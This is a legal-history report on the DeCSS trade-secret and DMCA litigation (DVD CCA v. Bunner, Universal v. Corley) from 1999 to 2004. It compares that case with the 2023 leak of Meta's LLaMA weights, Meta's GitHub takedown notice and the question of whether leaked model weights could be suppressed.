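# DVD CCA v. Bunner and the DeCSS case as a precedent for suppressing leaked model weights

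## DeCSS, the two lawsuits and the first injunction, 1999 to 2001

*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* was a California lawsuit over DeCSS, a small program that decrypts film DVDs and that spread across the web in the autumn of 1999. The case raised the question of whether a court can get a secret file back once it is online. People now ask the same about model weights, the numbers that training an AI model produces and that, with a little code, are enough to run it. Weights are also a file that anyone can copy, and Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023.

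The plaintiff was the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), the industry body that licensed the encryption on film DVDs. Andrew Bunner was one of many defendants who had put DeCSS on a website. He had found the program in public and reposted it, rather than breaking the encryption himself. Much of the legal difficulty comes from his being a republisher.

### The legal terms

DVD CCA sued under trade secret law. A trade secret is information that has value because outsiders do not generally know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. The California statute, as set out in the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and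 espionage as improper means. Reverse engineering, which is working backwards from a finished product to see how it works, is not improper on its own. A republisher can therefore be liable only if the information is still secret and the republisher knew or should have known that it was improperly obtained.

DVD CCA asked for an injunction but no money. A preliminary injunction is a court order that forbids some conduct until trial. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. If the conduct is speech, the order may be a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it happens and which US courts presume unconstitutional. Courts are more lenient when a restriction is content neutral, meaning that it is justified without reference to the content of the speech.

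The film studios sued under a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). One part bans circumventing copy protection and dealing in tools that do so. Another lets a copyright owner send a host a takedown notice demanding that it remove material, and lets the user who posted it answer with a counter-notice. Only the ban on tools mattered in the DeCSS litigation.

### How CSS worked and how DeCSS undid it

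The electronics companies Toshiba and Matsushita developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) because the studios would not release films on DVD without some protection, since digital films can be copied repeatedly without losing quality. The studios adopted CSS in 1996 and began selling discs early in 1997. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who tried the case, gives this history in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

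CSS scrambles a film using an algorithm, which is a kind of mathematical formula, and keys, which are strings of 0s and 1s that supply the formula's values. The disc holds some of the keys and the player holds others, called player keys. A player cannot show the film without the algorithm and a valid player key, so manufacturers needed both. From October 1996 the industry supplied them under licences that required confidentiality, and hundreds of manufacturers took one. The players they sold to the public contained the secret in hidden form. The computer scientist Touretzky (2001) explained in a court declaration that the player key was in a chip in a hardware player, or in an obscured piece of code in a software player.

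Different products had different keys so that the studios could drop a leaked key from future discs. They did this once, in 1999, with the key that DeCSS used. But the encryption itself was weak. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, the security expert Schneier (1999) pointed to the 40-bit key and a poor algorithm. On 8 November 1999, Frank Stevenson's *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999) reported flaws so severe that one hardly needed a player key to decrypt a disc, which meant that changing keys would now help little.

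DeCSS dates from late September 1999. Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, and two people he knew online under pseudonyms reverse engineered a licensed software player from Xing Technology and found the algorithm and keys. According to a Wired report excerpted in Linux Today's *The DVD Hack*, Xing had accidentally left its key unencrypted. Xing's click-through licence prohibited reverse engineering, and DVD CCA based its whole claim of improper means on users' acceptance of that licence.

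It is much less clear who, if anyone, clicked. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the Oslo City Court later found that two others had sent Johansen the main algorithms, and that he combined them and added a graphical interface. In the Norwegian appeal, according to the Observatory, the court attributed the decryption program to a German known as "the nomad". Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen of criminal charges in January 2003 (PBS NewsHour, *Teen Acquitted of Hollywood Piracy Charges*, 2003) and again on appeal that December.

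Johansen testified that he wanted to build a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system. No licensed player for Linux existed at the time, so its users had no lawful way to watch the discs they bought on it. He said DeCSS ran on Windows only because Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs. Kaplan had doubts about this account, and noted that Johansen in any case knew that people could copy the decrypted files. DeCSS was useful both for building a Linux player and for copying films. An expert for the studios used it to decrypt a shop-bought film in 20 to 45 minutes, and a free compression program could then shrink such a file to fit on a one-dollar blank CD.

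### How fast it spread

The fullest chronology is in the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). In July 1999, before DeCSS appeared, programmers on the news site Slashdot were already discussing code that someone had obtained by reverse engineering a DVD decoder. One of them advised spreading it as widely as possible before lawyers took an interest.

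DeCSS appeared on 6 October 1999 as object code, the form that a computer runs. The source code, which programmers can read and modify, followed on or around 25 October. Lawyers for the film industry learned of the posting the same day, and Bunner learned of it from Slashdot about a day later. Between 4 and 23 November the lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers, demanding that they remove the program or links to it. About 25 of the 66 sites came down. DeCSS disappeared from Johansen's own site around 8 November, but a link to it was back by about 11 December.

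DVD CCA sued on 27 December. It told the court that since 25 October at least 118 web pages, in 11 states and 11 countries, had displayed DeCSS or linked to it, and that about 93 still did. By that count, seven weeks of demands had removed roughly a fifth of the known pages. The program had spread further, because the count included only pages DVD CCA had found and left out copies on people's own computers. The California Court of Appeal later treated it as undisputed that hundreds of sites had posted the program by the day of the suit.

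The lawsuit then led to more copying, even before any judge had issued an order. Some defendants refused to take their pages down. On 28 December people handed out diskettes and fliers at the courthouse that supposedly contained the code. Others made T-shirts with parts of it printed on the back, and there were contests for the best way to spread it further. The court refused a temporary restraining order, a short emergency ban, on 29 December, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Notice* (1999), and set a hearing for January.

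### The order of 21 January 2000

Judge William Elfving granted the preliminary injunction on 21 January 2000. His order, the Superior Court of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2000), barred the named defendants from posting or otherwise distributing DeCSS, the CSS keys or algorithms, or anything derived from them. The defendants could still discuss and criticise CSS as long as they did not disclose the protected information.

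On whether CSS was a trade secret, Elfving found that it had value because outsiders did not know it, and that the industry had kept it secret for nearly three years. The defendants argued that 40-bit encryption was too weak to count as a reasonable effort to protect it. He answered that export rules had limited the encryption's strength, and that protection can be reasonable even if a clever thief gets past it.

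Elfving's finding on improper means is the weakest part of the order, and he came close to admitting this. He accepted that reverse engineering is lawful, so the claim depended on Xing's click-through licence. DVD CCA had no direct evidence that Johansen had done the reverse engineering or clicked to accept the licence, and Elfving called its case "problematic at this pre-discovery stage". He relied instead on circumstantial evidence, most of it from defendants who had boasted of their disrespect for the law. He also inferred from this boasting that the defendants knew of the impropriety, so other people's remarks helped to prove what a defendant like Bunner knew.

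The judge thought the balance of harms strongly favored DVD CCA. The defendants would only have to delete some files, while DVD CCA risked losing its secret permanently. It could not just switch to a new code, because millions of people already owned discs and players.

The remaining difficulty was that DeCSS had been on the web for over three months. Elfving held that posting a secret online does not by itself destroy it, since otherwise thieves would have every reason to post what they took "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible". He added that DVD CCA had moved promptly to investigate, send letters and then sue. The concern about incentives is serious, but the statutory test is whether people generally know the information, and a bad incentive is not evidence that they do not. Elfving said little about how many people had the program by then, and this omission became decisive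 when the Court of Appeal reversed the order in 2004.

DVD CCA had also asked for a ban on knowingly linking to sites that carried DeCSS. Elfving refused, calling such a ban "overbroad and extremely burdensome". He reasoned that the web depends on links and that a site's owner cannot be held responsible for everything on the sites it links to. He also thought the ban unnecessary because he had already prohibited the posting of DeCSS. This last reason is hard to follow, because his order covered only the defendants and a link could still lead to a copy on someone else's site.

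The judge wrote that he was "mindful of the many enforcement problems", but that a likelihood of disobedience, or of foreign courts declining to help, was no reason to deny relief to a plaintiff entitled to it. DVD CCA was responsible for enforcing the order and had to post a $10,000 bond. The order did not expressly weigh the defendants' free speech rights, and Bunner, the only defendant to appeal, won his first reversal on that ground in November 2001 (McCullagh, 2001, *California state court reverses injunction against DeCSS*).

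### The New York case

Eight film studios had meanwhile sued in federal court in New York. Their main target was Eric Corley, who published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* and had posted DeCSS on its website in November 1999 alongside an article about it. Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction against posting DeCSS on 20 January 2000, a day before Elfving's order. Corley took the program down but kept his links to other sites that had it, and he urged readers to post copies. By July 2000 his list had grown to nearly five hundred links.

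After a six-day trial, Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000. The DMCA forbids anyone to offer the public a technology that is primarily designed to circumvent a measure controlling access to a copyrighted work, that has only limited commercially significant use apart from that, or that the person offering it markets for that use. Secrecy is not part of this test, so offering DeCSS would be unlawful even if every programmer knew how CSS worked. It also did not help Corley that CSS was easy to break or that DeCSS might serve Linux users, because neither fact is relevant to the test.

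Kaplan went further than Elfving and also banned links, but he set a strict test. The studios had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread it. Corley's campaign for more copies made this easy to prove.

Corley also argued that an injunction was futile because DeCSS was already everywhere, and compared it to locking the barn door after the horse has gone. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but gave two answers. The first, much like Elfving's, was about incentives. If futility were a defense, a defendant who expected an injunction would have reason to get others to break the law too. The second was that a court can stop someone from setting fire to a pasture even if a wildfire is approaching and part of the pasture has already burned.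 Someone who did not have DeCSS might still get it from Corley's busy site, and that was harm enough. This is a good reason to restrain Corley, but not to expect that the program would become hard to find. Kaplan claimed only that his decision would put others on notice.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the judgment on 28 November 2001 in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*. The judges agreed with Corley that computer code is speech, since programmers read it and learn from it. But code also makes a computer act, almost at once and with little human effort, and they held that the injunction targeted only that function. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. The restriction was therefore content neutral, and it survived because it served a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The judges conceded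 that every outcome was unattractive, since a court had to tolerate either some loss of communication or some unlawful decryption, and they left that choice to Congress.

The New York injunction stood and stopped Corley from hosting DeCSS, but the program remained easy to get. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted in the same opinion that DeCSS was still widely available online. While the appeal was pending, Corley's site went on listing the addresses of sites that had it, without live links, and Openlaw's *DeCSS*, a page at Harvard, pointed out that the plaintiffs' court filings also contained a list of them. *Descramble That DVD in 7 Lines* (McCullagh, 2001) reported that in March 2001 two programmers, Keith Winstein and Marc Horowitz, produced a DVD descrambler in seven lines of Perl. People hardly needed DeCSS any more. The number of sites with the program gradually fell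 over the next few years, but in the spring of 2004 it was still easy to find. *Who posts DeCSS and why* (Eschenfelder, Howard and Desai, 2005) found that most of the people who posted it gave no reason. Many of those who did said they wanted to play DVDs on free software, and none of the sites presented DeCSS as a tool for piracy.

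## The appeal rulings of 2001, 2003 and 2004

Bunner's appeal lasted four years and produced three rulings. The Court of Appeal reversed the injunction in 2001 on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court of California rejected those grounds in 2003, and in 2004 the Court of Appeal reversed the injunction again, this time because DVD CCA had not proved its trade secret case. By then the injunction made little difference to Bunner's website. He had told DVD CCA's lawyers by phone on the day it sued that he would take the site down, and by mid-January 2000 the program seemed to be gone from its original address. But the injunction did stop him from posting the program again.

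### November 2001: an invalid prior restraint

Three judges of the California Court of Appeal ruled for Bunner on 1 November 2001 (*CA Appellate Decision Overturning DeCSS Injunction in DVDCCA v. Bunner*, 2001). They assumed, without checking Elfving's findings, that DVD CCA could probably prove its allegations, and asked whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out the injunction anyway.

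The judges called DeCSS "pure speech" because Bunner had posted source code, which programmers use to explain methods to one another. It was still speech even though it could be compiled and run, and even though Bunner was repeating another person's work. The judges said the compiled version, object code, would not convey ideas, so on their view it would not be speech.

DVD CCA pointed out that courts routinely forbid people to disclose trade secrets. The judges answered that the defendants in those cases had used the secret or broken a promise to keep it, and Bunner had done neither. DVD CCA also relied on copyright cases, where injunctions are common. But the Constitution authorizes copyright, copyrights expire, and the fair use exception lets people copy for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. California's trade secret statute has no such exception, and a trade secret can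 last forever.

The judges therefore treated the injunction as a prior restraint and applied a test that allows such an order only if publication threatens an interest more fundamental than the First Amendment itself. In 1971 the US Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed a threat to national security. Protecting a commercial secret could hardly be a stronger reason to block publication. The California Court of Appeal ruled only on an order made before trial, so it left open whether DVD CCA could recover damages from Bunner or win a permanent injunction after a full trial.

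### August 2003: the Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court of California agreed to hear the case in February 2002. A year later Bunner asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, and filed declarations that hundreds of places on the internet still offered DeCSS. The justices refused, with only Justice Carlos Moreno in favor of dismissal. On 25 August 2003 a five-justice majority reversed the Court of Appeal in an opinion by Justice Janice Rogers Brown.

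Like the Court of Appeal, the majority took Elfving's findings as true. It assumed that CSS was still a secret despite its publication online, that DeCSS disclosed it, that the program's creator had used improper means, and that Bunner knew or had reason to know this. It also assumed that DVD CCA would suffer irreparable harm without the order. All of these points were in dispute, and the rest of the opinion depends on them.

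The majority agreed that code is speech and extended this to object code, because each form of a program expresses the same idea even if few people can read it. The First Amendment therefore applied, but this did not settle how strictly.

The level of First Amendment scrutiny depended on whether the injunction was content neutral. The majority held that it was, because its purpose was to protect DVD CCA's property, not to express disagreement with anything Bunner had to say. The order named the information that Bunner could not publish, which makes it look like a restriction on content, but any order that protects a piece of information has to identify it. The majority compared the case to a US Supreme Court decision that allowed an injunction against promotional use of the word "Olympic", although that order named the word it restricted.

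A content-neutral injunction must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest, under the test from *Madsen v. Women's Health Center*, a 1994 US Supreme Court case about protesters outside an abortion clinic. The majority found two such interests, encouraging innovation and maintaining commercial ethics. Because a secret loses its value once it is out, the majority could think of no milder remedy than a ban on disclosure. On commercial ethics, it borrowed the rule that a person who knowingly buys stolen goods has no better claim to them than the thief.

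Bunner's best precedent was *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 US Supreme Court decision. Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials during contract negotiations, and a radio host broadcast the tape though he had reason to know the recording was illegal. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast because the information was true and of public concern. Bunner had also passed on something that another person had obtained. The California majority replied that the Court had expressly declined to rule on trade secrets in *Bartnicki*, and that the workings of CSS were not a matter of public concern. In its view, Bunner posted the code so that people could use and improve it, and only "computer encryption enthusiasts" would care what it expressed. He could still argue about DVD encryption without publishing the secret.

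Finally, the majority held that the injunction was not a prior restraint, because it was content neutral and based on Bunner's earlier unlawful conduct. But no court had tried Bunner. Elfving had found only that DVD CCA would probably win, and the majority had not reviewed that finding.

"Our decision today is quite limited," Brown wrote. The injunction was compatible with free speech if trade secret law justified it, and the Court of Appeal now had to examine the whole record for itself to decide whether it did. In the column *The California Supreme Court’s Recent Decision On DeCSS, the DVD Encryption-Cracking Code*, former First Amendment lawyer Hilden (2003) called the free speech holding a "no-brainer" but pointed out that the battle over the trade secret was "never even fought".

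### Justice Moreno's concurrence

Moreno agreed that the First Amendment does not rule out every injunction of this kind, but he thought the majority had misread *Madsen*. The protesters in that case could still say whatever they liked outside a 36-foot buffer zone. Elfving's order banned Bunner from publishing certain information anywhere, and did so before a trial. If CSS turned out not to be a secret, the court would have silenced lawful speech in the meantime. Moreno thought the rule against prior restraints exists to prevent that danger.

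Moreno wanted to make such orders harder to get. A California judge can normally grant a preliminary injunction when the legal questions are merely "grave and difficult", as long as the balance of harms favors the plaintiff. Moreno would require the plaintiff to show that it is likely to win, whatever the balance of harms, and would have appeal judges review the evidence without deferring to the trial judge. The burden would be higher still if the secret involved a matter of public concern. Justice Kathryn Werdegar preferred Moreno's account of prior restraint to the majority's, but joined the majority in leaving the facts to the Court of Appeal.

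Moreno was ready to decide the facts himself, and he called DVD CCA's claim "patently without merit". Nobody knew when Bunner had posted the program or how widely available it was at the time. According to the official comment on California's statute, information in a trade journal is readily ascertainable, and a method that everyone in an industry knows is not a secret even if the general public doesn't know it. Moreno saw no reason to treat information on numerous websites differently.

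Moreno also corrected a mistake in Elfving's order. Elfving had relied on DVD CCA's speed in responding to the leak, but even a perfectly diligent owner can have no claim against a republisher if the information is no longer secret. Moreno doubted the claim of improper means as well, because he did not think a consumer licence could make reverse engineering improper for people who had never agreed to it.

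### Criticism and defense of the 2003 ruling

Eaton-Salners (2004), in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that almost any technical information would fail the majority's test for public concern, because the test depends on whether the general public can see a message in the information. The article quotes the computer scientist Edward Felten, who observed that only accountants can interpret Enron's raw finances and only a few engineers fully understand the Space Shuttle's wing, yet both are of public concern. It also argues that the majority overread *Bartnicki*, since the US Supreme Court had mentioned trade secrets only as an example of what it was not deciding.

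Felten's objection is a good one, and evidence in the case supported it. The cryptography researcher David Wagner had told the trial court that publishing flaws in supposedly secure systems alerts the public to them, and that the DeCSS source code let people analyze DVD security without tedious reverse engineering. Eaton-Salners also points to the T-shirts, the protests and the huge number of websites, but this evidence is weaker because it shows that DeCSS was popular. If popularity were enough, defendants could turn any secret into a matter of public concern by campaigning to spread it.

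The law professor Pamela Samuelson objected to the ruling on prior restraint. *Resolving Conflicts Between Trade Secrets and the First Amendment* (Samuelson, 2003), written before the decision, explained that trade secret law rarely collides with free speech because a business that steals a secret usually wants to keep it from everyone else, just as the owner does. *Principles for Resolving Conflicts between Trade Secrets and the First Amendment* (Samuelson, 2007) accepted that injunctions are generally fine in such ordinary cases, but argued that the rule against prior restraints should apply when people who took no part in any wrongdoing obtain non-public information and disclose it to enhance public discourse. If the majority meant otherwise, she wrote, its reasoning was "flawed". Bunner may not fit this description. He had no part in the reverse engineering, but he said he posted DeCSS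 to help Linux users play DVDs and to let programmers improve it, which is closer to sharing a tool than to contributing to public discourse.

The best defense of the majority came from another law professor, Richard Epstein, who had also argued its side in court. Epstein, Long and colleagues (2002), in *Brief of Microsoft Corporation, Ford Motor Company, the Boeing Company, Sears, Roebuck*, compared trade secrets with defamation. A defamed person can reply, but no reply makes a secret private again, and damages often cannot replace the owner's loss. Epstein (2014), in *The Irrelevance of the First Amendment to the Modern Regulation*, likened someone who knowingly receives a stolen secret to someone who knowingly buys stolen goods. This argument is strong early in a leak, because without such a rule a thief could destroy a secret by passing it to a friend with a website.

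The analogy works less well once the secret has spread. A buyer can return a stolen painting, but Bunner could not give DVD CCA its secret back by deleting his copy if thousands of other people had one. Epstein and colleagues argued that if earlier publication weakens the owner's interest, it weakens the defendant's equally, because one more copy adds nothing to public discussion. An injunction might still prevent a good deal of copying and deter other people. The Court of Appeal now had to decide whether that was enough to justify one.

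### February 2004: the two dates

On 21 January 2004, after both sides had filed their briefs, DVD CCA moved to drop the whole suit and asked the Court of Appeal to dismiss the appeal as moot. A year earlier it had opposed Bunner's request to end the case as moot. Eaton-Salners inferred that DVD CCA now thought its case too weak to be worth the expense, and suggested that Johansen's second acquittal, less than a month before the motion, may have played a part. Bunner wanted a ruling, and the judges agreed to give one because the issues were important and might otherwise keep arising without being reviewed.

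On 27 February 2004 the same three California Court of Appeal judges who had ruled for Bunner in 2001 reversed the injunction again. This time they examined whether the evidence supported Elfving's findings with "convincing clarity".

The judges explained that if CSS was already public knowledge when Bunner posted DeCSS, he had not disclosed a secret and was not liable. If CSS had become public by the time Elfving granted the injunction, a ban on disclosure could not protect its secrecy, even if Bunner had broken the law earlier.

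DVD CCA had no evidence of when Bunner posted DeCSS. The letters that the film industry's lawyers sent in November did not include his name or web address. By the first week of that month, online news magazines were telling readers they could download the program for free. The July discussions on Slashdot also suggested to the judges that a worldwide audience had been waiting for it. Bunner might have been liable if he had posted it within hours of hearing about it, but probably not if he had waited until late November.

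DVD CCA argued that the date was irrelevant as long as Bunner knew, or should have known, that the program had an improper origin. Otherwise, it said, thieves would gain by spreading secrets widely, as Elfving had warned. The judges replied that a wrongdoer could still be held liable at trial after a preliminary injunction was refused, and that the evidence of improper means was very thin. They also rejected DVD CCA's proposed rule because it could make ordinary members of the public liable just for telling someone else. When a leak is in the news, almost everyone who comes across the information will also have heard that it was obtained improperly. A republisher who knows of the improper origin is therefore liable only if the information is still secret.

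Hundreds of sites had posted DeCSS before DVD CCA sued, so the judges inferred that by the date of the injunction the people most interested in the program could already get it. They cited the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which an injunction can prevent further harm or take away an unfair head start. An injunction that can do neither serves only to punish or deter, which is ordinarily not a good enough reason to grant one in a trade secret case. DVD CCA had not shown that more posting would add to the harm already done by the general release. The Restatement's rule defeats Epstein's argument about deterrence. He also suggested that an order might still preserve some of the secret's value, but DVD CCA did not have the evidence needed to support this. Kaplan's order against Corley had avoided the problem because secrecy was irrelevant under the DMCA.

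Because the trade secret claim had failed, the judges held that the injunction burdened more speech than necessary and was an unlawful prior restraint. This was consistent with the 2003 decision, which had approved the injunction only on the assumption that the claim was sound.

### The limits of the 2004 ruling

The judges said that a trade secret can survive being posted online if the posting is so obscure, brief or limited that competitors, and others who could profit from the information, do not generally learn of it. Moreno had said much the same, but he put the burden of proving continued secrecy on the owner. There is no fixed limit on how long a secret can be online before it is lost. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*, a 1995 case that Samuelson describes, a federal court held that Church of Scientology texts were no longer secret after ten days online, although they had also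 been available in an open court file.

The person who first took the secret is in a different position from a republisher. DVD CCA relied on *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber*, a 1966 federal appeal. The defendant had taken another company's secrets, used them to develop a storage system for the US Navy and later published them. The court held that the owner could still seek compensation from the original taker, even if everyone else was now free to copy the information. The California Court of Appeal accepted this, but pointed out that a right to damages for an earlier wrong does not justify an injunction to protect a secret that no longer exists.

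Damages do little for the owner if whoever first took the secret is anonymous or has no money. The judges shared the concern of a federal judge in another Scientology case that such a person can permanently destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to hold liable. They thought this behavior was unethical and probably broke other laws, but that a state still could not use trade secret law to remove information from the public domain.

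The 2004 decision reversed the injunction because DVD CCA had not met its burden of proof. The judges wrote that CSS "may have lost its trade secret status" and that there was no evidence to the contrary. They stressed that this was not a final judgment and that DVD CCA could still try to prove its case at trial. DVD CCA had already moved to drop its suit, however, and never presented its evidence at trial. People often summarize the decision as a finding that CSS was no longer a secret. Eaton-Salners, for instance, reports that the court found "no underlying trade secret". That reading goes further than the ruling, though it is understandable, because the judges also wrote that the secrets had quickly become available to anyone who wanted them. An owner who could show when a defendant posted a file, and that few people had it both then and when the court acted, might get an injunction under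 the same law.

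## The LLaMA leak of 2023 set against the DeCSS timeline

In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a much larger file than DeCSS. LLaMA is Meta's family of language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that, according to Meta, even the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 on many tests and could run on a single data-center chip.

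Meta began offering LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, and Meta approved them case by case. Meta sent approved applicants the weights themselves, whereas companies such as OpenAI let people use their newest models only through the companies' own servers.

### From release to torrent in a week

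A user called llamanon posted the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a large file from one another's computers without a central server. The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dated the post to 3 March, but Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* put it at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday (2 March). The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *llama issues 3*, a dataset of posts from Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows that someone proposed adding a torrent there at 23:05 UTC on 2 March.

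That proposal was a pull request, a suggested change that any GitHub user can submit to someone else's project. Its title, "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", was a joke at the expense of Meta's application process. Meta did not post the link itself, but it seems to have been slow to remove it. On 11 March, the programmer Simon Willison's setup guide, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, still pointed readers to "this cheeky pull request" for the weights.

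Meta would not discuss whether the leaked files were authentic, but an engineer who compared them with the official ones told The Verge that they matched. Meta acknowledged in a statement to Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company also said it would not give up open research.

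### Meta's notices and llama-dl

By 7 March, Meta was asking sites to remove the model. Vice reported that day that one user's GitHub repository (project folder) was offline after a complaint. The best documented request concerns llama-dl, another repository, by Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn.

While downloading the torrent, Presser found that llamanon had left a personal download link in it. The link still worked, and it downloaded the weights from Meta's servers far faster than the torrent did. Over the weekend of 4 and 5 March he published a short script that used the link, which Meta shut off within about two hours. In an interview he posted under his username, shawwn, Presser said he left a party at around two in the morning and spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that did not charge for downloads. He then changed the script to use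 his copy. It could download the full 219 gigabytes in under two hours. By 6 March more than 140,000 people had viewed his announcement, and he assumed that thousands had downloaded the model.

On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). It named only llama-dl but alleged that "all or most of the forks", other users' copies of the repository, infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice covered far more pages than all of the film industry's letters about DeCSS. But llama-dl was mainly a script, and removing copies of it from GitHub did not delete the weights from Presser's storage or anyone's computer. In this respect the notice was more like the ban on links, which Elfving had refused, than his ban on posting the program.

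Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and did not mention trade secrets. One likely reason is that the owner of a trade secret has no equivalent of the DMCA takedown notice and may have to sue.

Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta did not appear to have taken further legal action by early 2024, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. This outcome does not settle the copyright question, because GitHub does not judge who is right. Under its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days after a valid counter-notice and then restores the material unless the copyright owner sues. Meta may have doubted its copyright claim, or it may have seen little point in suing over a file that had already been widely copied.

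### How far the weights had spread

LLaMA's size could have slowed the leak. DeCSS fit on a floppy disk, while the full LLaMA download needed a large hard drive and the biggest model needed expensive hardware. But programmers soon made the smaller models much easier to run. Analytics India Magazine reported that within days of the leak, people had LLaMA working on a single consumer graphics card, and one researcher ran the 7-billion-parameter version on an ordinary processor.

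On 11 March Willison ran that version on a laptop using llama.cpp, a program by Georgi Gerganov. Gerganov reduced the model to 4 gigabytes through quantization, which saves space by storing each weight less precisely. The next day another programmer ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card (Willison, 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). All of this happened before Meta sent its notice about llama-dl.

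People were also training LLaMA further for new uses. Researchers at Stanford made a version called Alpaca that followed instructions, but they held back its weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked copy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. This is a drawback of partial suppression, because takedown notices work best on people with a reputation to protect, who are usually the least dangerous users.

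The LLaMA weights have stayed online since the leak. In February 2025, the Hugging Face page *llama 7B*, which offered the original 7-billion-parameter model, showed 193,615 downloads in a month. Its uploader, huggyllama, asked that only people with Meta's approval use the model. TheBloke's *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, a compressed copy of the 65-billion-parameter model, was still online in July 2026.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

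On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They criticized the "seemingly minimal protections" around LLaMA's release and said Meta should have known that the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had sent any takedown notices. They also accepted that open models can help safety research and competition. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming a commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

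Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the head of its research group, Joelle Pineau, wanted to release the next version widely. Fortune (2024) reported that the leaked model had by then become popular with developers. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and Mintlify's *Llama 2 Community License* lists commercial use and distribution among the things its licence allows. The leak may have made this decision easier, but LeCun and Pineau also expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply. Meta did not give up its claims, however. It required anyone distributing Llama 2 to include a copyright notice, and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that in May 2026 the company got a project called Heretic to remove modified Llama models.

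### The two timelines

| | DeCSS | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| First public posting | 6 October 1999; source code around 25 October | 2 March 2023 |
| First known demand for removal | 4 November, after 29 days (10 days after the source code) | By 7 March, within 5 days |
| Legal action | Lawsuit on 27 December, after 82 days; injunction on 21 January 2000, after 107 days | Copyright notice against llama-dl on 20 March, after 18 days; no known lawsuit over the leak |
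| Wide availability | News sites told readers they could download it by the first week of November, after about 4 weeks; hundreds of sites had posted it by the day of the lawsuit | Public torrent on the first day; fast public mirror within about 3 days; 403 linked repositories by the time GitHub acted on the notice |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because they count different things (web pages, torrents and GitHub repositories). Still, Meta was faster than DVD CCA at every stage where both acted, though its speed did not help it much. Presser's mirror was online before the first reported takedown request. Moreno's point about diligent owners applies to Meta too.

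### Were the weights a secret in the first place?

No court ruled on the LLaMA leak, so the rest of this section is this report's own hypothetical. It assumes that Meta had brought a trade secret claim in California and that the judge followed the 2004 decision in *Bunner*. Meta would first have had to show that the weights were still secret when llamanon posted them.

Meta could have pointed out that Elfving accepted CSS as a secret even though hundreds of manufacturers held it. Meta reviewed each application, limited the use of the weights and, by Presser's account, gave each recipient a separate download link, which would help it trace a leak. The weights also had obvious commercial value, and a competitor could not run LLaMA from Meta's published paper alone.

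The best argument against a trade secret claim by Meta is in its own licence. CSS licensees had to promise confidentiality, but Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* let researchers "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software for their own non-commercial research. Meta could reply that the licence was personal and that recipients could not sublicense it, so they had no right to release the model publicly. But a licence can limit what people do with a file without requiring them to keep it secret, just as authors and publishers restrict the copying of books that anyone can buy.

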